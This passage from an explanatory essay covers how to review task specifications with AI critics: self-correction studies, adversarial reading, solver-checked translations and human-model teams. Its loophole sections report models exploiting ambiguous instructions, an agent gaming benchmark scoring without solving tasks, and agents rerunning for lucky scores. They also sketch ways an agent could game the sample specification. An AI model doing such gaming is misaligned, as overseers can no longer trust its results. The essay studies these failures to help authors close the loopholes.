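Without the answer key, the models' scores fell. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a correct answer wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

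The wording of the review request explains part of the drop in scores. In the mathematics test, the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. When the team asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify whether its answer was correct, its score went from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. Llama-2, a weaker open model, still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same neutral request. Unaided review therefore seems not to have helped the better model, and to have done it little harm when the request was neutral.

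Having several copies of a model criticize one another's answers didn't help much either. Three copies of GPT-3.5, writing six responses between them, scored 83.2% on the mathematics problems, while taking the most common answer from six independent attempts scored 85.3%.

One of the earlier successes depended on a flawed task statement. *Self-Refine*, a 2023 method for revising text with a model's own feedback, included a writing task that gave the model 20 to 30 words to use. The first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing words. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Adding the missing requirement to the first prompt helped much more. The model then used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and revising the text lowered that to 75.1%.

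### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Self-correction requires a model to find a mistake and then fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words, tracking objects and doing arithmetic. A reviewer had to name the first step with a mistake, or report that there was none. In one solution, for example, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

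People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, was right 52.9% of the time. It did best when it judged each step separately, but this also made the models more likely to report mistakes in sound solutions, because each check was another chance to raise a false alarm.

Fixing mistakes was much easier than finding them. When Tyen and colleagues told a model which step was wrong and had it continue from there, results improved on all five tasks, with little harm to solutions that were already correct. They also trained a small classifier on other tasks, and it located mistakes better than a large model that was simply asked to find them. This supports the case for trained critics, at least for the models of 2023.

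Later work mostly supports the view that finding mistakes is harder than fixing them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate a mistake in a student's solution even when given the correct solution. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier study in which simply asking a model for feedback led it to correct itself successfully on general tasks. The survey found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning for self-correction, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it.

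The main job of a specification's reviewer is to find flaws. Once someone points out that the sample statement asks for a probe on activations the agent doesn't have, the author can fix it in a minute. There are also flaws the reviewer should not fix alone. A model can notice that "one item in five" has two readings, but only the author can say which one was intended. Correction, the ability that Tyen and colleagues found to be reliable, is therefore less useful here than finding flaws.

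Self-correction lowered accuracy in the experiments by Huang and colleagues because the models acted on their own mistaken reviews. If the model only lists possible flaws and a person decides what to change, a mistaken comment leaves a sound specification intact. The contractors in the study by Saunders and colleagues worked this way, which may be one reason self-critique helped them when self-correction failed elsewhere.

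The survey's point about outside feedback also applies here, because a model reviewing its own specification can do more than reread it. For example, the sample statement has a rule that allows unlimited runs. The model could train one mediocre detector with 30 random seeds and check whether the best run exceeds 90%. It would then have evidence about the loophole that it lacked when it wrote the rule.

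### Why models overlook their own mistakes

A model might miss its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because something about reviewing its own text gets in the way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continues from there. Some errors are as plain as claiming that 1 + 1 is 3. Others come from solutions to mathematics problems. The measure is

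blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. On school mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97.4% of errors in the user's message and 65.5% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655 / 0.974, or about 33%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%.

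Tsui attributes this to the examples developers use to train assistants, which are mostly polished answers. He counted words such as "wait" and "however" that often introduce a correction. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example had none. In two large sets of reasoning examples, which show a model working through a problem at length, the typical example had 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

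These results are weaker evidence about reviewing a draft than they seem, because nobody in the experiment asks the model to check anything. The test measures whether the model corrects itself spontaneously in the middle of a reply. A request for review may have some of the same effect as "Wait". The errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that small models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had been capable of catching those errors. They still missed the other 90% or so when the text came from a user, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct them. Reviewing a draft in a new session might remove the blind spot, but it would not supply missing knowledge.

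Another proposed cause is that models prefer their own writing, as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) claims about models that grade text. This is hard to establish because a model may give its own text a higher grade when the text is in fact better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) sanity-checks such measurements. A grading bias would matter less to someone who asks only for a list of flaws, but it could still do damage if the model approves its own draft and stops looking for flaws.

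More direct evidence comes from a test of models that answer questions about sound recordings. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by six models and used two other models and human reviewers to label each step right or wrong. The six models then judged the steps. Four were worse at judging their own reasoning than that of the other models, and two were better. Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1 showed the largest drop when judging their own reasoning, but they were also the best critics overall.

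Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can have the same weaknesses when writing and reviewing, so a false assumption behind its answer also seems sound on review. Their comparison leaves open the possibility that a strong model's mistakes are subtler than those of weaker models, and so harder for any critic to catch. Ruling this out would require comparing how well different critics judge the same reasoning. The finding is also about audio, where a model that mishears a recording once may well mishear it again.

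### Self-critique with newer models

The models that Huang and colleagues tested are long obsolete, and developers have since changed how they train models. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards them for correct final answers. They often correct themselves as they work. Tsui found that these models' blind spot was small and sometimes negative. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching the reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

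The 2023 result is no longer good evidence that models cannot correct themselves. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench and tested many methods on common sense, mathematics and code. It found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex problems. Some of those methods use outside information or extra training, so unaided review does not account for all the gains.

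For reasoning models, the added methods brought only limited improvement and took a lot of time. Asking a model to reason step by step was competitive with the more elaborate methods. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, improved steadily over repeated revisions, so the gains appear to be real but small. One possible explanation is that such models already do much of their checking while they write. A separate review would then have fewer mistakes left to find, and those would be the ones the model's own checking tends to miss.

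Reasoning models did well in Tsui's test but had the largest deficits in the audio test by Zhao and colleagues. The difference may be due to where the errors came from. Tsui planted errors that the model had no reason to believe, while the models in the audio test judged errors they had made themselves. A model could be very good at catching a slip and still be poor at questioning something it believes. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

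If the explanation is right, self-critique should work much better on some flaws in a specification than on others. Suppose a current model had written the sample statement. If asked to compare every instruction with the list of materials, it would probably notice the impossible probe on M's activations, because that is a slip. If asked what the detector would do in everyday traffic, it might also work out the number of false alarms. The labels would be harder, because if the model treated every false answer as deceptive when it wrote the statement, rereading the sentence would give it no new reason to separate lies from honest mistakes.

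There is still a good case for using self-critique as a draft's first review. It takes one more request to a model that is already running, and nobody has to train a critic or collect examples. Even if it catches only small mistakes, later reviewers can spend their time on harder flaws.

The writer may also know things that an outside critic cannot learn from the text. When a researcher explains a project to a model in conversation and then asks it to draft the specification, the model can check the draft against that explanation. If the researcher mentioned that someone will have to read every flagged answer by hand, for example, the model can notice that plain accuracy is the wrong score.

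But the same conversation can hide a gap in the specification. If the researcher pasted in the 500 factual questions at the start, the model still has them in its context whenever it rereads the draft. "1912" then looks like an answer anyone could check, and the model may miss that the specification doesn't give the agent the questions.

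## The case for reading a specification as an adversary

Reviews usually begin with an open request, such as "review this draft", which leaves the reviewer to decide what deserves a comment. A model reviewing the sample statement might suggest defining "everyday traffic", adding headings or including an example of a deceptive answer. Such comments are reasonable and almost impossible to get wrong, and a critic can fill a page with them without mentioning any of the five numbered flaws.

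The argument for adversarial reading is that asking a model how to exploit a specification produces more useful answers than asking for general feedback. Suppose the author asks for a detector that would score 90% on the sample statement without detecting deception. The model then has to describe a specific submission rather than comment on style, and the author can check whether the rules allow that submission and even run it.

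*The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post from Vagabond Research, reports an experiment on how much the wording of a review request matters. In over 3,000 trials, five leading models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in live services, then reviewed their own work. They found the critical failure 13% of the time when asked for any concerns, and every time when asked a pointed question. For example, one program retried failed requests after fixed waits, and the models called its logic sound when they reviewed it. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it at once, they explained that the clients would all retry at the same moments and recommended the standard fix.

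The gap is huge, but anyone who thinks to ask about 1,000 clients already half suspects the bug and has done much of the reviewer's work. A fairer test would give the same model the same flawed specification twice, once with a neutral request and once with a general instruction to exploit the text. A limited search found no such experiment, so the case for adversarial reading rests on indirect evidence about three procedures.

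### Asking for the cheapest passing result

In the simplest procedure, the author asks a model for the result that takes the least work while satisfying every sentence of the specification, even if it isn't what the author probably wanted. The model also quotes the sentences that allow the result and gives the reason the author would object to it. The author then revises the specification to rule out that result and asks again.

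With the sample statement, the first answer would probably be to hold out the 1,000 answers that look easiest. Suppose the author then requires a random choice. The agent can still draw a new random set for every run and keep the luckiest result. If the detector's true accuracy is 88%, chance alone moves its score on 1,000 answers by about one percentage point from run to run. A single run then reaches 90% about 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

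1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ,

which is about 50% for 30 runs and 90% for 100.

A third request might reveal a gap in the compute limit. The eight-hour limit applies to each run, so an agent could train indefinitely by starting each run where the last one stopped.

Even after the author has closed all these gaps, a shortcut that breaks no rule may remain. If the agent had the questions, it could build a plain fact-checker and score close to 100% without testing for lying, because every false answer is labelled "deceptive". Asking a model to look for shortcuts could therefore lead it to the hidden assumption in the labels, that every false answer is a lie. But the model would still have to identify the fact-checker as something the author would object to.

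*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models find a convenient second meaning when they have a reason to look for one. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them, such as some gold rings. Handing over one ring literally satisfies the request. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models of several sizes.

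In a separate multiple-choice question, 11 of the 14 models always answered that the user wanted more than one object. One of the 11, Llama-3.1-70B, still gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, and both models did so even when they had 10,000 objects to give away. Most of the other models that understood the request gave more than one object. These included the larger reasoning models, which were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

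A second experiment used rules whose conditions can be grouped in two ways. In a card game, a player earned 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with the letter H, which earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself and 90 if the card must also be a diamond. Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a copy that swapped the payouts, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited these rules more than the other two commercial models, but fell far short of taking the better payout every time.

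The researchers asked about the user's intent separately, so their results don't directly measure how often noticing an ambiguity led a model to exploit it. Llama-3.1-70B understood "some" in every case and exploited it in two-thirds, while other models understood it equally well and mostly complied. A model's failure to exploit a specification is therefore poor evidence that the specification has no loophole. Asking several models several times would be safer.

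Claude's written reasoning in the card game is more encouraging because it shows adversarial reading working as it should. Claude first read the rule in the ordinary way and worked out that it would get 10 points. It then looked for another valid reading, because its instructions were to get as many points as possible, and claimed 90. But this is a single example, and Choi and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

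### Comparing independent readings

In the second procedure, the author gives the specification to a model in several new sessions, asks it each time to work out what it would do, and looks for differences between the answers.

The author would do better to ask each session for the code that splits the data, then run all the versions on the same file, because the reported counts don't show whether a model interpreted "one item in five" in the sample statement as answers or questions. Either way, it will report training on 4,000 answers and testing on 1,000. If the code holds out whole questions, no question will have answers on both sides of the split. If it holds out answers at random, the chance that none of a question's ten answers is held out is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so around 446 of the 500 questions will appear on both sides.

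A handful of sessions may not be enough to expose a less common reading. If a share p of readers takes one meaning and the rest take another, the chance that n independent readings include both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one reader in five adopts a particular meaning, five readings reveal the ambiguity 67% of the time and ten reveal it 89% of the time.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, automated this kind of comparison. Their system, VERIMED, checks requirements for medical devices, and they tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into a logical formula five times, at a setting that makes its output vary. The formulas all used the same 85 variables, such as flow rates and whether an alarm is on.

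VERIMED then compares the translations with a solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy given formulas. Given two translations, the solver looks for a state of the machine that satisfies one but not the other. If no such state exists, the translations are equivalent. If the solver finds one, the author gets a concrete case where the two readings differ. For example, two requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

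The solver found disagreements in 12 of the 64 requirements. Claude rewrote those 12 using the disputed cases, and eventually all five translations of every requirement agreed.

That agreement shows that Claude reads the new wording one way, which may not be the way the manufacturer intended. Only someone who knows the machine can say which limit applies at 200, and VERIMED passes the rewritten requirement to the user for review. The five translations also came from one model, so if that model shares an assumption with the requirement's author, all five will contain it and the solver will find no disagreement. Disagreement is therefore much better evidence of ambiguity than agreement is of clarity. Hall and Eiers define a requirement as ambiguous if its translations disagree, so the count of 12 doesn't show how many of these requirements would confuse an engineer.

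A test with planted flaws showed that a logical consistency check can miss errors. The researchers altered each of the 64 requirements in turn, for instance by changing a threshold or a control action. The solver checked each altered set for contradictions and found none. The original rules require the machine to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold. One altered version required the opposite, yet it was still consistent with the other 63 requirements. Comparing each altered requirement with its original exposed 63 of the 64 changes, but someone writing a new specification has no correct original to compare it with.

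VERIMED also provides some evidence that concrete failures are useful. In another experiment, Claude answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation, and a solver rejected answers that broke the requirements. Claude's final answers were correct 55.4% of the time without feedback, 80.0% when it was told which requirements it had broken, and 98.5% when it was also shown a specific state in which its answer failed. The same solver supplied the feedback and graded the answers, which may flatter the result. Still, an author revising a specification might also find a failing case more useful than a comment that a sentence is unclear.

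### Letting an agent attempt the task

In the third procedure, an agent attempts a small version of the task, and the specification's author looks for places where the result follows the text but misses its purpose. The agent should record all the decisions the text left to it, because the finished work may not show them.

An agent working on the sample statement would open the data and find answers such as "1912" without their questions. When it reached the comparison with a linear probe, it would have no activations to train the probe on. It might stop there, use another model's activations, or leave the comparison out, and any of these would alert an attentive author to the contradiction. The author could then count the agent's runs, read the code that splits the data, and try the detector on ordinary traffic, where the false alarms would be easy to notice even if nobody had done the arithmetic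 beforehand.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to look for weaknesses in how benchmarks score their tasks. The agent got full or nearly full marks on six of eight well-known benchmarks without solving a single task. Many people had presumably read the instructions for these widely used benchmarks without seeing how weak the scoring was. However, the weaknesses were in the scoring system, so a critic that sees only a written task statement might not find them.

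Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley work, told Buntz that the field needs better "specification engineering", by which he means writing specifications that agents can act on without confusion. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes using the team's tool in rounds, in which it proposes exploits and then applies fixes. On benchmarks whose basic design was sound, the share of tasks it could exploit fell below 10% within three rounds. Some exploits that the tool cannot find probably remain, but an author could use the same cycle on a task statement.

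The Berkeley agent was looking for weaknesses. An agent that is just doing the task may never use a loophole, and how often agents exploit them depends heavily on the model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan found that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in scoring 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. A trial run with a model like Astra would be a poor test for loopholes, though it would still reveal missing materials and impossible instructions. To find loopholes, the specification's author would have to ask the model to look for them or use a model that exploits them more readily.

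### Rules that nobody has told the critic

All three procedures work best when someone can recognise that a result is wrong. Anyone can see that an instruction is impossible, but a result caused by a hidden assumption is wrong only by a standard the author never wrote down.

Anthropic tested a similar problem in software in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which is about programs that break the implicit rules for how they should behave. For example, a compression program may return a slightly altered file without any error message. Someone who doesn't know that the file should come back unchanged has no reason to object.

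Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports the results of a test on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired code and had to submit inputs that triggered the bug. A bug counted as found only if an input made the unrepaired and repaired versions behave differently, so a plausible complaint alone did not count. The researchers ran each method three times per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run.

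Ordinary code review found 11 of the 21 bugs when the model had to infer the broken rule from the code, and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule. Informal correctness proofs, in which the model argues step by step that the program obeys its rules, found 8 bugs without the rule and all 21 with it. Two methods that combined the model with conventional testing tools found none without the rule and very few with it.

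The model could evidently find nearly all of these bugs once it knew what counted as wrong. This suggests that a specification's author should give the critic a separate list of requirements for any good result. For the sample statement, the list might include "the detector must tell lies from honest mistakes" and "it must work on questions it has never seen". The critic would then try to design a submission that passes the specification but violates one of these requirements. Given the first requirement, it would be much more likely to notice that the labels mark every mistake as a lie.

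However, authors can't list assumptions they aren't aware of. The critic could instead propose the rules, perhaps 20 of them, and the author could mark which ones matter, since recognising a rule is usually easier than thinking of it. The author's list can also pass the author's blind spots on to the critic, so a reviewer who has seen only the specification would still be worth having.

The improvement from 11 to 20 bugs probably overstates what such a list would achieve. Anthropic's researchers gave the model the rule that the program broke, which also showed it where to look, much as the question about 1,000 clients did. An author's list would contain mostly rules that the specification doesn't break.

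Newer models are also better at inferring rules for themselves. When reviewing code without being given a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the later models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the counts still rose from zero to one to five, but even the best model missed four. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" remains a challenge.

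The informal proofs suggest another request that an author could make. A critic could try to prove that any submission that passes the sample statement achieves its goal. The argument might go as follows:

1. A passing detector agrees with at least 90% of the held-out labels.
2. The labels mark deception.
3. The held-out answers resemble M's everyday traffic.
4. The detector will therefore catch deception in everyday traffic.

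Writing out the argument forces the critic to state the second and third steps, and both are false. Category Labs, a company that uses formal proofs to verify blockchain software, reports a case of this kind in *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, where a proof exposed a fault in its code that ordinary review by Claude had missed. But in Anthropic's test, proofs did worse than plain review when the model had to infer the rule. A proof is probably most useful after the author has confirmed what a good result must do.

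### Far-fetched exploits and unlikely readings

One objection to adversarial reading is that a model told to break a text will always report something. For example, it might propose that the agent retrain M never to lie, which would make the detector unnecessary, even though the sample statement rules this out by withholding M's weights. If there are too many such proposals, the author could stop reading them, as with false alarms in code review.

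Security research shows that a model can find real flaws but overstate their severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a security vendor's figures on flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software. External firms reviewed 1,900 of the candidate flaws and confirmed about 91% as real, although the ones they reviewed were probably among the better candidates. The model's severity ratings were much less reliable. Of 27 published flaws with independent ratings, the model overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. It rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating.

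In one of those cases, the maintainers rated the flaw low-severity because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. As Help Net Security notes, severity depends on how people deploy the software, and a reviewer can learn little about that from the source code. A critic of a specification has the same difficulty if it doesn't know what the agent can access or who will check the work. The author can reduce the problem by supplying those facts and requiring the critic to name the permissions each exploit needs. Running an exploit on a small scale would settle many of the remaining doubts.

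Asking a model to misread the text raises a similar difficulty, because it invites unlikely readings. Almost any sentence has a second meaning if a reader tries hard enough, and "item" in the sample statement could in theory mean a single word. Independent readings work better because every reader is trying to comply, so a meaning turns up only if someone adopts it. But a solver like VERIMED's treats every difference alike, whether the readings differ at one exact flow rate or across the whole range, so a person still has to judge which differences matter.

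A rare exploit may still be worth preventing when many agents work on the same task. Re-runs in search of a lucky score were rare in the study by Chen and colleagues, but one reached the top three. Keeping only the best-scoring result favours agents that found a loophole, so a behaviour that is rare among all agents can be common among the winners.

The author doesn't have to add a rule for every exploit. Each addition makes the specification longer, and contradictions are easier to miss in a longer text. Rewriting makes sense when the fix is short, such as allowing a single final run. For less likely exploits, the author can leave the text unchanged and check the finished work, as Chen and colleagues did when they searched for re-runs.

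## The case for human-model teams

Someone has to decide which of a critic's comments justify changing the text. In a human-model team, that person also adds comments on flaws the critic missed.

The case for human-model teams is that people and models tend to fail differently. A model can check every sentence of a long document and list dozens of possible problems, but some of them will be false. A person lists fewer problems, but an author knows things the text leaves out. If a critic objects that the sample statement doesn't say which GPU to use, an author whose lab has only one kind can delete the comment in seconds.

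Reviews of scientific papers show a similar split. In the reviews that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares, AI systems wrote 61% of all comments and concentrated on technical matters such as experiments and formal mathematics. People wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or the paper as a whole. These counts don't measure whether the comments were correct.

### CriticGPT's team experiment

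McAleese and colleagues tested human-model teams with the contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code. Some contractors wrote a critique from scratch. Others got a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added any.

Human-model teams caught the serious bugs far more often than people working alone, and about as often as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone.

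Whether the team beat the critic depends on the measure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the team failed to exceed the AI's own performance, which is true of completeness. McAleese and colleagues count the experiment as a success because the team avoided the trade-off between finding more real flaws and inventing more false ones. At a similar level of completeness, the team's critiques had fewer false claims and trivial complaints than the critic's did at any setting.

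An example shows how deleting comments can do this. Suppose a critic's long setting returns eight comments on the sample statement, four of them real, for a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.50. A shorter setting returns four comments, three of them real, for a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.75. If the author deletes three of the false comments from the long list, recall stays at 0.80 and precision rises to 0.80, which beats both settings. If the author also deletes one real comment, recall falls to 0.60 and precision to 0.75, the same as the short setting achieves without any human work.

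A person therefore improves on the trade-off only by judging the comments more accurately than the critic's own scoring. The contractors did this even though they missed many bugs when working alone, perhaps because checking a specific claim about a program is easier than finding the bug. They could also run the code.

An author deleting comments on their own specification is in a different position from the contractors, who were reviewing someone else's work. If the critic points out that a false answer in the sample statement might be an honest mistake, an author who assumes that M knows the answers will think the comment is wrong and delete it. The author knows best what the text means, but is also the person most likely to delete a correct comment about a hidden assumption. A colleague who reads the deleted comments could catch some of these errors.

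### Students inspecting requirements

The closest test on written specifications had a less encouraging result. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florence to inspect requirements for two simple video games. The Arkanoid document had 40 requirements, 21 of them flawed, and the Snake document had 39, 19 of them flawed.

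The flaws were "requirements smells", which are signs of a possible problem. The nine types included vague pronouns, passive voice, negative phrases, ambiguities, and contradictions between requirements. One researcher planted more smells in existing documents, and three researchers then agreed on an answer key.

All the students first attended a lesson on inspection and how to write prompts. In the first session, 17 students inspected the Arkanoid document by themselves and 17 could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. A week later, the groups swapped conditions and inspected the Snake document. They had no time limit. For each requirement, they marked any smell they saw and whether it was likely to cause a misunderstanding.

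Students' F1 scores for finding smells were about 8% lower with ChatGPT than without it. The 95% credible intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. ChatGPT made no clear difference to how long students took or how well they judged the harmfulness of the smells they found. The researchers report F1 but not separate detection rates, so it is unclear whether students with ChatGPT missed more smells or raised more false alarms.

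Broccia and colleagues think the students relied on ChatGPT too much, handing over part of the inspection and reading the requirements less closely themselves. They also suggest that early use of ChatGPT hindered learning. Students who began without it improved by about 12% between sessions, compared with about 7% for those who began with it. But everyone inspected Arkanoid first and Snake second, so some of the improvement may have come from the second document being easier.

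Over-reliance is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. If it were the cause, students who used ChatGPT for more requirements should have done worse, but the amount of use they reported had no clear effect. ChatGPT may also have given poor advice. The experiment didn't test ChatGPT by itself, so it can't show whether the advice was poor or students misused good advice.

### Why the two results differ

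Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. OpenAI's raters looked for serious bugs that a critique had missed. Broccia and colleagues gave each of the nine smells equal weight, so a negative phrase mattered as much as a contradiction. For example, one Snake requirement states that the snake "must not collide with any side of the board". The answer key marks this as a smell because of the "not", but it is harmless, and a model asked to find problems might sensibly ignore it. The study also had about 20 smells spread over nine types, so missing one or two of a type could change a student's score a lot.

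The people differed too, since the contractors were experienced with Python and the students were beginners at inspection. But Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* that experience alone doesn't make a team work. Their 29 developers, who had programmed for 11 years on average, wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted flaws. They wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers had prepared this last kind of review themselves but presented it as automatic.

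Developers working from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted flaws. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also reported 50%, and those who started from the complete review usually reported all the flaws. This is good evidence that the critic's quality matters, because the developers and the procedure were otherwise the same. CriticGPT's training for the job may therefore explain much of its team's success, whereas the students in Florence had an ordinary assistant and had to write their own prompts.

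The experiment by Tufano and colleagues also shows a drawback of giving a person the critique first. ChatGPT's reviews already identified 42% of the planted flaws on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They kept 89% of the issues in those reviews and mostly commented on the lines already flagged. They reported more minor problems than developers working from scratch, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

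They could in theory have done much better. If developers find 50% of the flaws alone and the critic finds 42%, and the two miss flaws independently, together they should find

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71,

or 71%. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are hard for everyone, but there is a lot of room between 50% and 71%.

CriticGPT's contractors also saw the critique first and added little to it. Seeing the critique first seems to keep a team's recall close to the critic's. This did little harm with CriticGPT, which found more than the contractors could, but it would do more harm with a critic that misses most hidden assumptions. The Florence experiment can't show whether the order matters, because students could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked.

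### When the model does better alone

A good enough critic model might not need a person's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples.

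Overall, human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. They beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times.

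Most of those systems were not generative AI, but newer models have not changed the finding so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that combinations fell short of the better partner by 0.35. This figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers made only small checks, so it may contain errors that a conventional review would have caught.

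Individual experiments show the same pattern. The first two rows below come from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in the 2024 review. The third is from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used GPT-5. The last is from Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), whose *From Tool to Teammate* tested a customized GPT-4 with 70 physicians.

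| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing kidney disease | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Diagnosing complex general cases | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |

In the last row, the gap between the teams and the model is small enough to be due to chance. The kidney result is more striking because doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions still did about 20 points worse than GPT-5.

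Reviewing a specification could resemble either the bird example or the kidney example, depending on the comment. If a current model reports that the sample statement requires a probe on activations the agent doesn't have, an author who overrules it is probably making a mistake. If the question is whether "one item in five" means answers or questions, the author decides. So it makes sense to give the person and the model different questions instead of having both judge everything. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

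### Ways of dividing the work

The simplest arrangement is to show the reviewer the critique at the start, as OpenAI did. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred an AI review upfront to one they could consult on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But reviewers' preferences are weak evidence of how many flaws they find, particularly if the critique narrows where they look.

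Alternatively, the person can write down their own findings before opening the critique. Tufano and colleagues suggest this, and Broccia and colleagues recommend using the model only after the inspection. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned test in which students submit a review that they can't change afterwards, then either receive AI feedback or continue unaided for the same amount of time. The unaided group is important because people may find more flaws on a second look even without help.

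The trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no advantage in the person going first. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

In the person-first procedure, however, physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its analysis still seemed to follow them. Specification reviewers can easily avoid this problem by giving the critic the text without their notes.

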